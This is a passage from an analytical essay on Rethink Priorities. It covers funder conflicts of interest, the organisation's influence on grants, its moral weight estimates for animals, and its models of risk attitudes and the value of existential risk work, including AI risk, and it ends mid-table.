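Open Philanthropy was Rethink Priorities' largest funder in 2023 and had commissioned 78% of the global health team's early reports. It also funds charities in the areas those reports cover, so an unfavourable report may cast doubt on its past grants. Researchers who hope to work for a funder also have a personal reason to avoid offending it. Staff move between Rethink Priorities and funders, and some of its visiting fellows later took jobs at Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge.

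Wildeford has said that he and his colleagues sometimes disagree with their funders about what is most valuable. In 2023 the organization was preparing in case Open Philanthropy gave less for animal research because of changes in its priorities, and Wildeford asked small donors to help keep the organization intellectually independent. The global health team has also looked for other clients, but GiveWell had commissioned six of the nine reports listed in Rethink Priorities' *Global Health and Development Department Impact Update* (2024). The range of clients was wider in 2025 and included the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and the Nature Conservancy's Alaska office.

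The team had a second reason to seek out clients that do not already choose projects by cost-effectiveness. If a foundation like this moves $10 million from projects that do 1 unit of good per dollar to projects that do 3, it gains 20 million units. A careful funder that improves a $10 million programme from 10 units per dollar to 11 gains only 10 million.

Some clients commission research about themselves. Lafiya Nigeria, a family planning charity, had the team model its cost-effectiveness. The researchers estimated that the charity was preventing unintended pregnancies for $19 each at the start of 2024, and that the cost would fall to $5 by the end of 2025 if the charity expanded as planned. The estimate may well be sound, and Lafiya's co-director called the model more thorough than the charity's own. But charities use such figures to raise money, so donors should know that Lafiya commissioned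 the estimate.

The AI work creates another conflict of interest. The AI Strategy team plans to tell funders what the field lacks, while its colleagues host AI projects for a fee and look for new ones to support. The team's researchers could easily come to see a gap wherever the organization has a project ready to fill it. People have also raised the question of bias about the organization's Cross-Cause Fund.

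Outsiders find it hard to check for bias when they can't read the research. In 2023, a little over half of Rethink Priorities' research was not public, because it was confidential or nobody had time to prepare it. By the first half of 2024, the global health team expected to publish nine of its ten reports. But clients still help edit reports and approve them before publication, so readers can't tell whether the unpublished ones contain less welcome conclusions.

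The organization has several safeguards:

- **Disclosure.** A published report names the client. In Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to Lead Paint in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, for example, an editorial note says that GiveWell commissioned the work and does not necessarily endorse the conclusions.
- **Visible reasoning.** Researchers give their sources, say how confident they are, and point out the main uncertainties. On divisive subjects they try to interview experts who disagree.
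- **Access.** Readers can ask for an unpublished global health report through an online form.
- **Protected gifts.** If a donor worries that a gift for one cause will merely free up money for another, the organization can raise that cause's budget by the full amount.

The visible reasoning is probably the most useful of these, because it let GiveWell take individual surveys out of the fishing report and adjust them. GiveWell halved the Kenyan figure, for example, because it guessed that only half of the fine nets there were mosquito nets. At the time the global health team described its process, managers and colleagues did all the reviewing, but the team hoped to exchange reviews with outside researchers.

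### Evidence that the work changed grants

Greig reported that the organization's research had directly informed more than $10 million of other groups' grants in 2023, an amount similar to its own budget. A report can inform a grant without changing it, as the fishing report did, so this figure is an upper limit on the amount granted because of the research.

In its 2024 update, the global health team credits a report on lead with influencing an $8 million grant but doesn't name the recipient. The grant may be the $8 million that GiveWell recommended for the charity Pure Earth in July 2021, soon after Rethink Priorities published its *Global lead exposure report* (2021). GiveWell's staff explain in *Pure Earth* that they chose lead mainly by comparing it with other public health problems. They estimated that lead did about a third as much harm as tobacco and received a tenth as much philanthropic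 money. If this is the right grant, the report may have helped, but GiveWell also had strong reasons of its own.

The update also describes a philanthropist who moved tens of millions of dollars to a better field after a contact shared the organization's research. That would be worth more than all the organization's other known successes in global health, but the update doesn't identify the philanthropist or the field, so outsiders can't check it.

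The best evidence that a client used Rethink Priorities' work comes from GiveWell, which was unsure whether it was counting some lives twice. A child whom a bed net saves from malaria this year may be unusually frail and need saving again next year, in which case GiveWell would count two lives saved instead of one. Rethink Priorities reviewed the evidence on this for GiveWell, which cited the report when it concluded that it might be overstating the number of lives saved by only about 10%. If so, a life that seemed to cost $4,500 to save really costs about $5,000. The research supported grants that GiveWell was already making.

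Clients have described other effects. The director of Family Empowerment Media said a Rethink Priorities review directly affected the charity's decision about a possible new area of work, and Charity Navigator called a study of how to rate charities by impact "pivotal" to its planning. Satisfied clients are more likely than disappointed ones to supply quotations. Davis and colleagues were developing a system to track what happens after a report and planned to present results in 2026.

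Commissioning research can be worthwhile even if most studies change nothing. A four-week study costs $30,000 to $60,000. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of making a $96 million grant 5% more effective, its expected value is the same as adding $48,000 to the grant, which roughly covers the cost. For a $1 million grant, the same study would have to be almost certain to produce a 5% improvement to be worth buying.

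## Rethink Priorities' moral weights: comparing animals with people

Rethink Priorities' researchers could leave fish welfare out of their report on mosquito nets, but any ranking that includes both people and animals needs an exchange rate between them. The organization's estimates come from its Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led from May 2021 to October 2022. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, gave a figure for each of eleven farmed species:

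**weight = probability that the species is sentient × its welfare range relative to a human's**

A sentient animal can feel pleasure or pain. Its welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in. If a person's welfare can run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range is a tenth of the person's. If there is a 90% chance that chickens are sentient, their moral weight is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Fischer set the top of the human scale at the average welfare of a person in full health, which is a fairly ordinary state.

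These weights compare how intense feelings can be at a single moment, so a weight of 0.33 doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with half a human's welfare range and a ten-year life. A person who lives to 80 has sixteen times that animal's total capacity for welfare.

To use these ranges as moral weights, Fischer needed to assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Hedonism raises animals' weights relative to humans', since friendship and achievement then matter only through how they feel. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that rejecting hedonism would change the gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten, because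 pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. Someone who thinks a human life has great value apart from any experience in it could reasonably want a larger correction.

### From traits to weights

Nobody can measure how intense a pig's pain is, so the team asked what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer concepts, decisions and emotions might also feel more intensely. *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits that could be signs of more intense feelings, such as anxiety-like behaviour, parental care, and the ability to drop a habit that no longer earns a reward. Reviewers searched the scientific literature and judged whether each species had each trait.

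Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the team turned these judgments into numbers:

1. **Simulate the traits.** "Likely yes" means a probability between 75% and 100%, "lean yes" between 50% and 75%, and so on down. "Unknown" counts as zero. A computer uses these probabilities to decide at random which traits the animal has, and does this 10,000 times.
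2. **Compare with humans.** The program adds up the traits, counting those the team trusted most five times as heavily as the others. It then divides by the human total, which assumes that humans have every trait.
3. **Apply several models.** Eight models use different sets of traits or different formulas. If an animal has half the traits, a simple count gives it a range of 0.5, but a model that cubes the totals gives 0.125.
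4. **Adjust for the speed of experience.** Some animals can see a light flickering when people see a steady glow, which might mean that they have more experience per second. The team gave this idea a 28% chance of being right.
5. **Multiply by the probability of sentience.**
6. **Combine the models.** A ninth model sets an animal's range equal to its number of neurons divided by a human's. Each of the nine has an equal chance of being correct.

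The sentience probabilities began as guesses that three Rethink Priorities researchers made in 2019. They had made no guess for salmon or carp, so the team used the one for crabs. The team then raised a guess if the animal showed more signs of sentience than people show in unconscious processes, and lowered it if the animal showed fewer. Duffy calls the number that controls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. The adjusted probabilities averaged 88% for chickens, 45% for salmon and 29% for black soldier flies.

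### The estimates and their revision

Fischer revised the method for the book *Weighing animal welfare* (2024). The new version gives 60% of the weight to a simple count of traits, 30% to a model based on neurons and other features of the nervous system, and 10% to a model in which all sentient animals have the same welfare range as humans. The last column below comes from Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, which quotes the book's averages without their ranges.

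| Species | 2023: 5th percentile | 2023: median | 2023: 95th percentile | 2023: mean (Duffy) | Book: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

Grilo reports that the figure for shrimp rose almost ninefold, but this compares the new mean, 0.27, with the old median. The old mean was already 0.19. The new mean is also hard to reconcile with the 40% probability of shrimp sentience that *Discussions of p(sentience) of small animals miss the point* quotes from the same book. If 0.27 were already adjusted for that probability, a sentient shrimp would have a welfare range of about 0.68, which is more than a pig's, so the figure may not include the adjustment.

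The estimates span very wide ranges, and Fischer calls the 2023 numbers placeholders. He is more confident about orders of magnitude. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, he has 65% credence that the farmed vertebrates he studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's.

The order of the species deserves less trust. "Unknown" counts as zero, so an animal can score low because few scientists have studied it. Bees scored higher than salmon (0.071 versus 0.056), which Fischer found implausible, but he knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it.

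### A cage-free campaign in human terms

To compare a cage-free campaign with bed nets, a donor also needs to know how much better a hen's life is outside a cage. In one example, Fischer assumes that a caged hen is halfway down the negative half of her range and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way down, so leaving the cage gains her 25% of that half. If her range is a tenth of a human's, each year out of the cage is worth 10% × 25% = 0.025 years of healthy human life.

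This assumes that hens can feel as bad as they can feel good. If a person's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −9 to 1, the hen's total range is still a tenth of the person's, but the gain rises to 0.045.

Suppose again that $5,000 can either buy 50,000 hen-years outside cages through a campaign or save a child who lives another fifty years. With symmetrical ranges, the campaign is worth 50,000 × 25% × the hen's weight, which equals the child's fifty years if the weight is 0.004.

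| Source of the hen's weight | Weight | Human-equivalent years from $5,000 | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 median | 0.332 | 4,150 | 83 times as good |
| 2023, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 25 | Half as good |
| Fischer's book, mean | 0.40 | 5,000 | 100 times as good |
| Neuron count | 0.0024 | 30 | 0.6 times as good |
| Grilo's compromise | 0.029 | 364 | 7 times as good |

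Switching from the project's median to neuron counts cuts the campaign's estimated value by a factor of about 136 and puts the nets ahead. As a compromise, Grilo uses the geometric mean of the two weights, which is the square root of their product.

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver lists some attractions of neuron counts, including that scientists can in principle measure them and that they correlate to some extent with cognitive abilities that might matter morally. But Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* reports no direct evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, and recommends them only as one measure among several. Many neurons may serve functions unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic. A philosopher of consciousness who had briefly worked on the project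 could think of no scientist or philosopher who holds that more neurons make experiences more intense. A critic replied that hardly anyone outside effective altruism had asked how the intensity of experiences compares between species.

These are good reasons not to rely on neuron counts alone, but nobody has tested whether an animal with more of the project's chosen traits feels more intense pain either.

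### The choice of unit

If a donor who is unsure between the two approaches averages their weights, the result is close to the higher one. Duffy's eight trait-based models average 0.368 for chickens. Adding the neuron model with a one-ninth share lowers this to about 0.33, and even a half share lowers it only to 0.19. In the example above, a donor would need more than 99% credence in neuron counts for nets to be the better choice.

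This happens partly because the calculation treats a human as the fixed unit. Open Philanthropy met the same problem when it tried to average its views about chickens. For simplicity, treat Duffy's eight models as a single view on which a chicken is worth 0.368 of a human:

| | Trait-based view (8/9) | Neuron view (1/9) | Average | Implied weight of a chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human as the unit | A chicken is worth 0.368 humans | A chicken is worth 0.0024 humans | 0.33 humans | 0.33 |
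| Chicken as the unit | A human is worth 2.7 chickens | A human is worth 410 chickens | 48 chickens | 0.021 |

The two weights differ by a factor of 16. With the lower weight, the cage-free campaign is only five times as good as the nets. For shrimp, the same calculation with Duffy's figures gives weights that differ by a factor of about 20,000. If the donor allows some chance that shrimp feel nothing, the average number of shrimp per human becomes infinite, which gives shrimp a weight of zero.

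One defence of using humans as the unit is that people know what their own pain is like and are unsure only about the animal's. This works if the models differ only about animals. It is weaker if they differ about what makes any experience intense, because they may then also differ about how intense human pain is. The project's calculations cannot reflect that difference because humans score exactly 1 in every model.

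Grilo's geometric mean avoids the problem because it gives the same ratio whichever species is the unit. But it falls to zero if even one view gives an animal no weight, however much weight the other views give it. I know of no averaging method that avoids both problems, and the published percentiles don't show how much the result depends on which method a donor chooses.

### Objections to the team's judgments

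Critics have also examined the choices the team made before any averaging. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, points out that the researchers used their own judgment to pick the traits, the models, the weights on each and the probabilities of sentience. They also scored each trait as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo can both count as "social". A list of 5,000 narrow traits instead of a few dozen would probably have favoured the more sophisticated animals. The team accepted all these limitations and said it had pointed out several from the start.

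Laing, who runs a charity that helps people, argues in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* that the project's main choices all favour animals. These include assuming hedonism, giving neuron counts a small role, and treating an animal's fear-like behaviour as a sign of fear as intense as a human's. Many of the researchers also had a background in animal welfare. Different choices could have made the weights 5 to 500 times lower, although Laing doesn't claim that any particular choice was wrong.

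Fischer replied that this is the question that matters, and that critics need to show which choices were mistaken. He also listed choices that disadvantaged animals. Animals got no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, or for traits that nobody had studied. Laing doubted that any of these choices would change the results by more than a factor of two.

*Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project* raises the problem of double counting. A pig scores separately for behaviour that resembles anxiety, fear, depression and panic, though an animal that shows one of these will probably show the others. The team had built a model that grouped related traits, but left it out of the 2023 estimates. Fischer agreed that double counting was a problem and said he now wants to combine very different estimation methods.

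The same critic takes the high scores of tiny animals as evidence that the traits are unreliable signs of sentience. Black soldier flies scored positively on 12 of 46 traits, including depression-like behaviour. Someone already almost sure that flies feel nothing should conclude that such behaviour is a poor sign of feeling. Fischer thought the critic's starting probability of 0.01% that these flies are sentient was overconfident, given how little anyone understands consciousness. That seems fair, but the project's own probabilities also began as personal guesses.

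The book's 10% share for equal ranges strongly affects these animals' weights. If shrimp have a 40% chance of being sentient, this model alone gives them a weight of 0.04, whatever scientists discover about their behaviour. One reader complained that the book seems to justify the shares of its three models in a single line.

### Nematodes, mites and ants

If moral weights fall slowly as animals get smaller, the smallest animals can dominate everything else because there are so many of them. Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, argues that organizations using the project's weights should also count soil nematodes (tiny worms), mites and springtails.

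For nematodes, Grilo took the results of two of the nine models from a Rethink Priorities spreadsheet and set the other seven to zero. With the team's 6.8% probability of sentience, this gives a weight of about 0.003. There are roughly 10^21 nematodes, so their combined capacity for welfare would be about 400 million times that of all living people. Any project that changed how people use land would then matter mainly for its effect on nematodes, and Grilo isn't sure whether nematodes' lives are good or bad.

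Fischer refuses to extend the method this far. He says the team built it for questions that decision-makers face, such as whether to prioritize hens over carp, and not as a general formula for any living thing. He would not apply it where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he says he has no exact cutoff. Forming a view on nematodes would take a separate project, and the team has no money for one. He says the team now stands behind only what it published in the book.

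Refusing to use a model outside its intended range is good practice, but the team's own figures make it hard to defend where it drew the line on which animals to include. Duffy's average probability of sentience was 8.2% for silkworms, which received a published weight in 2023, and 6.8% for nematodes. Duffy later explained that Fischer had included silkworms to see what the model implied, and did not think it really applied to them. A low probability of sentience is an even weaker reason to leave out ants, because their average was 30%, slightly above the 29% for black soldier flies, which are in the book. Grilo estimates that a cage-free campaign harms soil ants and termites about 20 times as much as it benefits hens, though that depends on very speculative guesses about the insects' lives.

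### What the weights do to human-centred causes

If the project's weights are even roughly right, the best campaigns for farmed animals do far more good per dollar than the best health charities. One reader of Laing's article estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens were 1,510 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. After that figure was divided by nearly 400 to account for Laing's objections, the campaigns were still about four times as cost-effective. Fischer makes a similar point about hedonism, arguing that even if other goods made a human's welfare range a hundred times larger relative to every animal's, campaigns for hens would still look very good in many calculations.

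A donor can still put people first by giving hens a weight close to the ratio of their neuron count to a human's, by rejecting unitarianism and holding that human welfare counts for more than an equal amount of animal welfare, or by refusing to average in human units. Each of these is a substantial commitment, and mild scepticism about the numbers is not enough without one of them.

According to Laing, 80,000 Hours relied heavily on Rethink Priorities' weights when it added factory farming to its list of the most pressing problems. Coefficient Giving's staff preferred lower weights. Rethink Priorities has used animal weights as an input to its Cross-Cause Fund since 2026, and its quiz for donors offers several settings for how much animals count. Apart from "only humans matter", the lowest setting gives a shrimp a thousandth of a human's weight, about a thousand times what the shrimp's neuron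 count would suggest.

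## Rethink Priorities' models of risk attitudes and existential risk

A donor who accepts Rethink Priorities' moral weights may still hesitate to spend money on helping shrimp, because the money does no good if shrimp feel nothing. Work on AI risk is even less likely to do good, since any one project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Someone who maximizes expected value accepts these odds if the possible benefit is large enough.

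In October and November 2023, Rethink Priorities published the CURVE sequence, a series of reports on whether donors should reason this way and what follows if they do. Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck introduced the series in *Causes and uncertainty*, where they doubted two common claims: that donors should choose whatever has the highest expected value, and that this makes reducing existential risk, including the risk from AI, the clear priority.

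Their doubt about the first claim starts with extreme cases. Suppose a stranger asks for a donor's wallet today and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the donor gives the promise any chance of being true, maximizing expected value can require handing over the wallet. Some moral theories also reject maximizing expected value altogether. Under contractualism, which asks what a donor could justify to each person affected, donors should probably prioritize the most reliable health charities.

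### Three kinds of risk aversion

Suppose option A saves 10 people for certain, and option B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million. B saves 100 lives in expectation, ten times as many as A, but many people would still choose A.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can justify that choice. The donor ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

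**risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …**

P₂ is the probability of getting outcome 2 or better, and r is a function that expresses the donor's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A risk-averse donor might use r(p) = p². Option B is then worth (1/10,000)² × 1,000,000 = 0.01 lives, while A is still worth 10, because the square of 1 is 1.

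Squaring probabilities is a fairly strong form of risk aversion. Duffy measured risk aversion by asking how high the chance of saving 1,000 people must be before a donor prefers it to saving 10 for certain. The answer is 1% for someone who maximizes expected value and 10% for someone who squares probabilities. Duffy used 5% as a moderate level, based on intuition and a Twitter poll. If r is a power of p, even someone with quite mild risk aversion, who requires just over about 2.5%, will choose A over B.

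So far the donor has applied the formula to the difference their own money makes. A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes can also apply it to the state of the whole world. Suppose B lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 10% to 9.99%. The chance of avoiding the disaster rises from 0.9 to 0.9001, and its square rises by about 0.00018, which is worth about 180 lives.

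| Attitude | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | 10 | 100 |
| Avoid making no difference (probabilities squared) | 10 | 0.01 |
| Avoid the worst outcomes (probabilities squared) | 10 | 180 |

The last two rows use the same formula and facts, but B is worth 18,000 times as much in one as in the other. Under the attitude in the last row, B is also worth less to pessimists than one might expect. If the disaster is 95% likely and B lowers this to 94.99%, B is worth only 10 lives, the same as A, because the formula discounts the chance of avoiding the disaster, which is already small.

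A third attitude, ambiguity aversion, concerns unknown probabilities. Suppose a donor considers two estimates of B equally likely: a 3 in 10,000 chance of saving a million people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. The expected values are 300 and −100 lives, which average 100. A donor who dislikes ambiguity gives the worse estimate extra weight, and if that weight is three-quarters, B's value falls to zero.

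In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak applies these ideas to donors and argues that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide money among several charities.

### Which causes gained and lost

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy applied the three attitudes to real and hypothetical projects. The existential risk projects came in two types. The "risky" type has a larger expected effect but is less likely to work and more likely to backfire, and the "conservative" type is the reverse. For each type, Duffy tried two assumptions about how long the benefit would last.

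The table shows the revised November 2023 results, converted from logarithms to approximate units of good per $1,000. In the expected-value column, a unit is a year of healthy human life. The units can differ between columns, so only values within the same column can be reliably compared.

| Project | Expected value | Avoid making no difference | Avoid the worst | Avoid unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
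| Risky existential risk project, 10,000–100,000 years | 100,000 | −200,000 | 20,000 | −130,000 |
| Conservative project, 10,000–100,000 years | 40,000 | −6,300 | 7,900 | 25,000 |
| Risky project, 100–1,000 years | 1,600 | −2,000 | 200 | −1,300 |
| Conservative project, 100–1,000 years | 630 | −63 | 79 | 320 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,600 | 130 | 500 | 63 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |
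| Bed nets | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

The negative numbers come from the chance of backfiring. Suppose a project has a 2 in 10,000 chance of saving a million people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million, for an expected value of 100 lives. With squared probabilities, the benefit shrinks to 0.04 lives and the harm doubles to 200, so the project is worth about −200 lives. A donor who needs only a 3% chance in Duffy's test would reject all four existential risk projects.

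Conservative projects do much better if the donor values lowering the probability of a catastrophe and only dislikes being uncertain about the size of the reduction. For that donor, the long-lasting conservative project still ranks above everything else in the table. A donor's view of AI safety work may therefore depend on whether they value actually preventing a catastrophe or making one less likely.

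In Duffy's figures, the wish to avoid the worst outcomes lowers the long-lasting risky project from 5,000 times as good as nets to 1,000 times, while cage-free campaigns stay at about 63 times. Fischer and Clatterbuck had expected this wish to favour work on existential risk, as it does in the example with options A and B. One reason for the difference is that Duffy's list of terrible states includes billions of suffering hens and shrimp as well as the loss of humanity's future, so the wish to avoid them also favours work on animal welfare.

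Cage-free campaigns did best across risk attitudes. They were more than ten times as valuable as nets under almost every attitude, and became harmful only at the highest level of one kind of difference-making aversion. But Duffy gave hens welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' own estimates. If hens' ranges are instead 1–4% of a human's, the campaigns are probably still better than nets, but by less than a factor of ten. Risk aversion also affects comparisons within causes. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as nets, but mild aversion to making no difference at least halves its value relative to them.

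When many donors each want to make a difference, their individual choices can add up to a result that is worse by their own formula. Suppose 10,000 donors choose between A and B, and the chances of success are independent. If each donor squares the probability and chooses A, together they save 100,000 people. If all choose B, they save a million on average and have a 63% chance of saving at least a million. The same formula applied to the group's total values B at about 476,000 lives, so as a group they should choose B. Duffy's model covers a single donation at one time, and Duffy lists repeated giving and mixed portfolios among its omissions.

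*Better difference-making views* raises another problem. Almost any action changes who suffers from later accidents, through long chains of small effects. Suppose a gift doesn't change the chance of a tornado but does change the circumstances in which one strikes. The world is no more dangerous, but a donor who gives extra weight to harm they cause will judge the gift worse than doing nothing. This attitude could therefore lead donors to do nothing in nearly every case.

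Rethink Priorities did not adopt any one of these attitudes for its own decisions. Davis wrote in a post that the organization planned to keep calculating expected value, which it thought would usually agree with a version that treats tiny probabilities as zero. It also planned to calculate risk-weighted values to look for options that do well under several theories.

### How the 2023 model values an existential risk project

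In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released an online calculator, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares health, animal and existential risk projects in healthy years of human life per $1,000. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations of values. For each combination, it also randomly sets whether a project succeeds, fails or backfires, so users can see how often their money would be wasted.

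For an existential risk project, the main inputs are:

- the chance that it succeeds;
- the chance that it backfires;
- how much it changes the risk;
- the yearly risk of extinction in each later period;
- how far into the future to count, which is 1,000 years unless the user changes it.

In simplified form, if success and backfiring change the risk by the same amount, these combine as follows:

**years of life gained = (chance of success − chance of backfiring) × change in risk × population × expected years of survival**

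Suppose a $1 billion project has a 10% chance of reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 2% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.008 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that equals saving 640,000 people in expectation, along with all the generations that would follow them.

The last factor depends on later risk. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every later century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries. If it is 0.01%, humanity can expect 10,000 more. Assuming a constant population, the project gains the following:

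| Later risk per century | Years of life per $1,000, counting 1,000 years | Years of life per $1,000, with no cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 417 | 640 |
| 1% | 612 | 6,400 |
| 0.01% | 640 | 640,000 |

A thousandfold reduction in later risk raises the result by about half with the cutoff and a thousandfold without it. Every version beats the roughly 20 years per $1,000 that nets achieve, but only the versions with the two lowest risk figures and no cutoff also beat cage-free campaigns in Duffy's estimates.

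The real model also lets humanity settle other star systems. If settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of that speed, so doubling the speed gives them eight times as many stars. The speed of expansion and the time until extinction affected the results more than anything else, including how good each life is. If a user allows some chance of fast expansion, existential risk work has an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how small that chance is.

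Existential risk projects therefore had the highest expected value under settings Rethink Priorities found plausible, provided the model looked far enough into the future. The best animal projects came out well ahead of the best health projects. But Rethink Priorities did not regard the model as a way to settle such comparisons, and the existential risk results were highly unstable. When users counted the distant future, the average could be positive in one run and negative in the next.

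A participant in the discussion of the model explained why. An existential risk project might prevent extinction in about 1 in 100,000 simulated cases. A run of 150,000 cases would contain one or two such cases on average, and about 22% of runs would contain none. If the largest case in a run is one where the project backfired, the average for that run is negative. The results stabilize only after billions of cases. The average does exist, but a donor who funds one project gets only one outcome.

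For AI, the default settings included a small project that would lower existential risk by 0.0001 to 0.0055 percentage points, and a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion with a 3% chance of success. According to one comment, the megaproject would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century for $8–20 billion. If the reduction is 0.6% of a 10% extinction risk, the megaproject would save an expected 4.8 million people now alive at $1,700 to $4,200 each, close to the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. If it is 0.6 percentage points, saving each life would cost a tenth as much.

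### The time of perils

The largest figures in the last table require low risk for a very long time, but people who work on existential risk usually think the risk is high now. High risk now is compatible with low risk later if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end in lasting safety if people get through it.

Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show why this assumption matters. Suppose first that the risk is the same in every century. At 20% per century, humanity can expect to last five centuries. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk cuts it by 2 percentage points and gains 2% of five centuries, or ten years. At 1% per century, humanity can expect to last a hundred centuries, but a tenth of the risk is 0.1 points, so the gain is again ten years. A higher risk makes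 the project's reduction larger but the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk would gain one century.

If the risk is instead 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 2% of 10,000 centuries, or 20,000 years rather than ten.

This story can determine the result even if a donor thinks it unlikely. Someone who gives it 1% credence, and 99% credence to a constant 10% risk, expects humanity to last about 110 centuries after surviving this one, and about 100 of those come from the 1% credence in this story.

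Rethink Priorities extended this kind of model to other patterns of risk, population growth and persistence (how long a project's effect lasts). It found that the value of reducing extinction risk varied enormously and was astronomical only under a few sets of assumptions.

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examined what people must believe to accept the version that relies on AI. On this view, unaligned AI is the main danger, and aligned AI, which would do what people want, is the way out of it. Bernard divided the argument into four claims:

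1. Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
2. Aligned AI will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
3. The future will then be long, large and good.
4. Morality gives great weight to bringing that future about.

He broke these into 18 premises. For example, aligned AI must be able to deal with engineered pandemics and great-power war, prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, stay aligned indefinitely, and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. There must also be no unknown danger ahead, and the lives of future people, animals and digital minds must not be bad overall.

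If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, someone who gives each a 75% chance should give the whole argument a 0.56% chance. At 50% each, the chance falls to 0.00038%. In the earlier example, the project gained 640,000 years of life per $1,000 if later risk was very low. Multiplying that by 0.56% leaves about 3,600 years, which is still more than cage-free campaigns achieve, while multiplying it by 0.00038% leaves 2.4 years, far less than nets achieve.

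Bernard warned readers not to take these products seriously, because the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. An AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be better at stopping dangerous AI. A reader, Michael St Jules, pointed out that the argument works even if AI is the only existential risk, and Bernard agreed. Companies now sell AI agents that can plan, so the premises that people can build such systems and will want to use them deserve probabilities far above 50%, though certainty about both would only quadruple the smaller product. As with Carlsmith's six steps, the number of stages also affects the answer. If the argument is reduced to its four main claims, at 50% each, its probability is 6.25%, about 16,000 times as high as with 18 premises. How sceptical a donor is of the weakest premises matters more.

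Asked which those were, Bernard said he was least sure that AI could drastically reduce other risks and stay aligned almost forever, and that the absence of unknown dangers seemed least plausible. He concluded that a donor who relies on this argument must be comfortable acting on a small probability, probably below 1%. That may be reasonable, since people buy fire insurance at such odds, but they can estimate those odds from records of past fires, and no comparable records exist for this argument.

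Thorstad made a related criticism in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He argued that people often treat a cut in risk over one period as if it were a cut over all time, ignore the other dangers humanity would still face, and neglect how populations change. Correcting these mistakes greatly lowers the value of existential risk work. A participant in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' model replied that such arguments imply an absurdly low probability that a civilization will spread between stars and become very hard to destroy. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether lasting safety is a real possibility.

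### Shorter horizons

Donors may also discount the distant future because forecasts about it are poor. Rethink Priorities tried to measure how quickly forecasts get worse, using randomized trials in development economics with results from 1 to 20 years after a programme began. According to Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence*, the researchers then used Bayesian updating, in which a less reliable estimate moves a person's beliefs less. In its simplest form, the share of weight that a forecast deserves is:

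**weight on the forecast = s² ÷ (s² + e²)**

Here s is the spread of true results among similar projects, and e is the typical error in the forecast. Suppose similar projects achieve nothing on average, and a forecast predicts 10 units of good. If s and e are equal, a donor should expect 5 units. If e is twice s because the forecast is longer-range, the donor should expect 2.

The team found that uncertainty grew gradually over the 20 years, which reduced the expected value of later effects. This supports some caution about long-term forecasts. But nobody can tell from 20 years of data on development programmes how uncertain to be about the next thousand years, or whether the effects of preventing extinction would fade in the same way.

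Another approach is to ask whether existential risk work is worthwhile for the next few generations alone. Duffy counted people over the next 120 to 180 years and devised twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. The table compares four of them with other options, using basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Option | Expected risk removed per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
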